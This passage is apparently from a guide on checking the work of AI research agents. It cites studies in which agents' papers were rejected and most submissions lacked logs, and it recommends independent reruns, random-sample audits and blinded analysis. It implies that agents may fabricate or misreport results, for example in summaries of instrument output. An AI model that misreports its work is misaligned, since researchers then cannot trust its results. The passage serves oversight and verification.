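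Good engineering does not guarantee a sound conclusion either. *Beyond fabrication* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

An independent check of a computational result means that someone other than the agent reruns the code from the raw data, traces the main numbers to the logs and compares the finished runs with a plan written beforehand. In the Carnegie Mellon study, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or logs. For a measurement like the single crystal's conductivity, the researcher should look at the instrument's own output, not the agent's summary of it. A model from another developer can do a first check, but it may miss the same faults.

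Checking everything may take too long, so a laboratory could check a random sample. If four of an agent's 20 reported results are faulty, checking five at random will find at least one of the faulty results 72% of the time, and finding one is reason enough to check the rest. Results that would change the ranking of the hypotheses should always get a full check. The adviser that proposed the grain-boundary hypothesis also should not be the only one to analyse the single crystal. Another adviser could analyse the same readings without knowing which sample is the crystal and which is the original ceramic.
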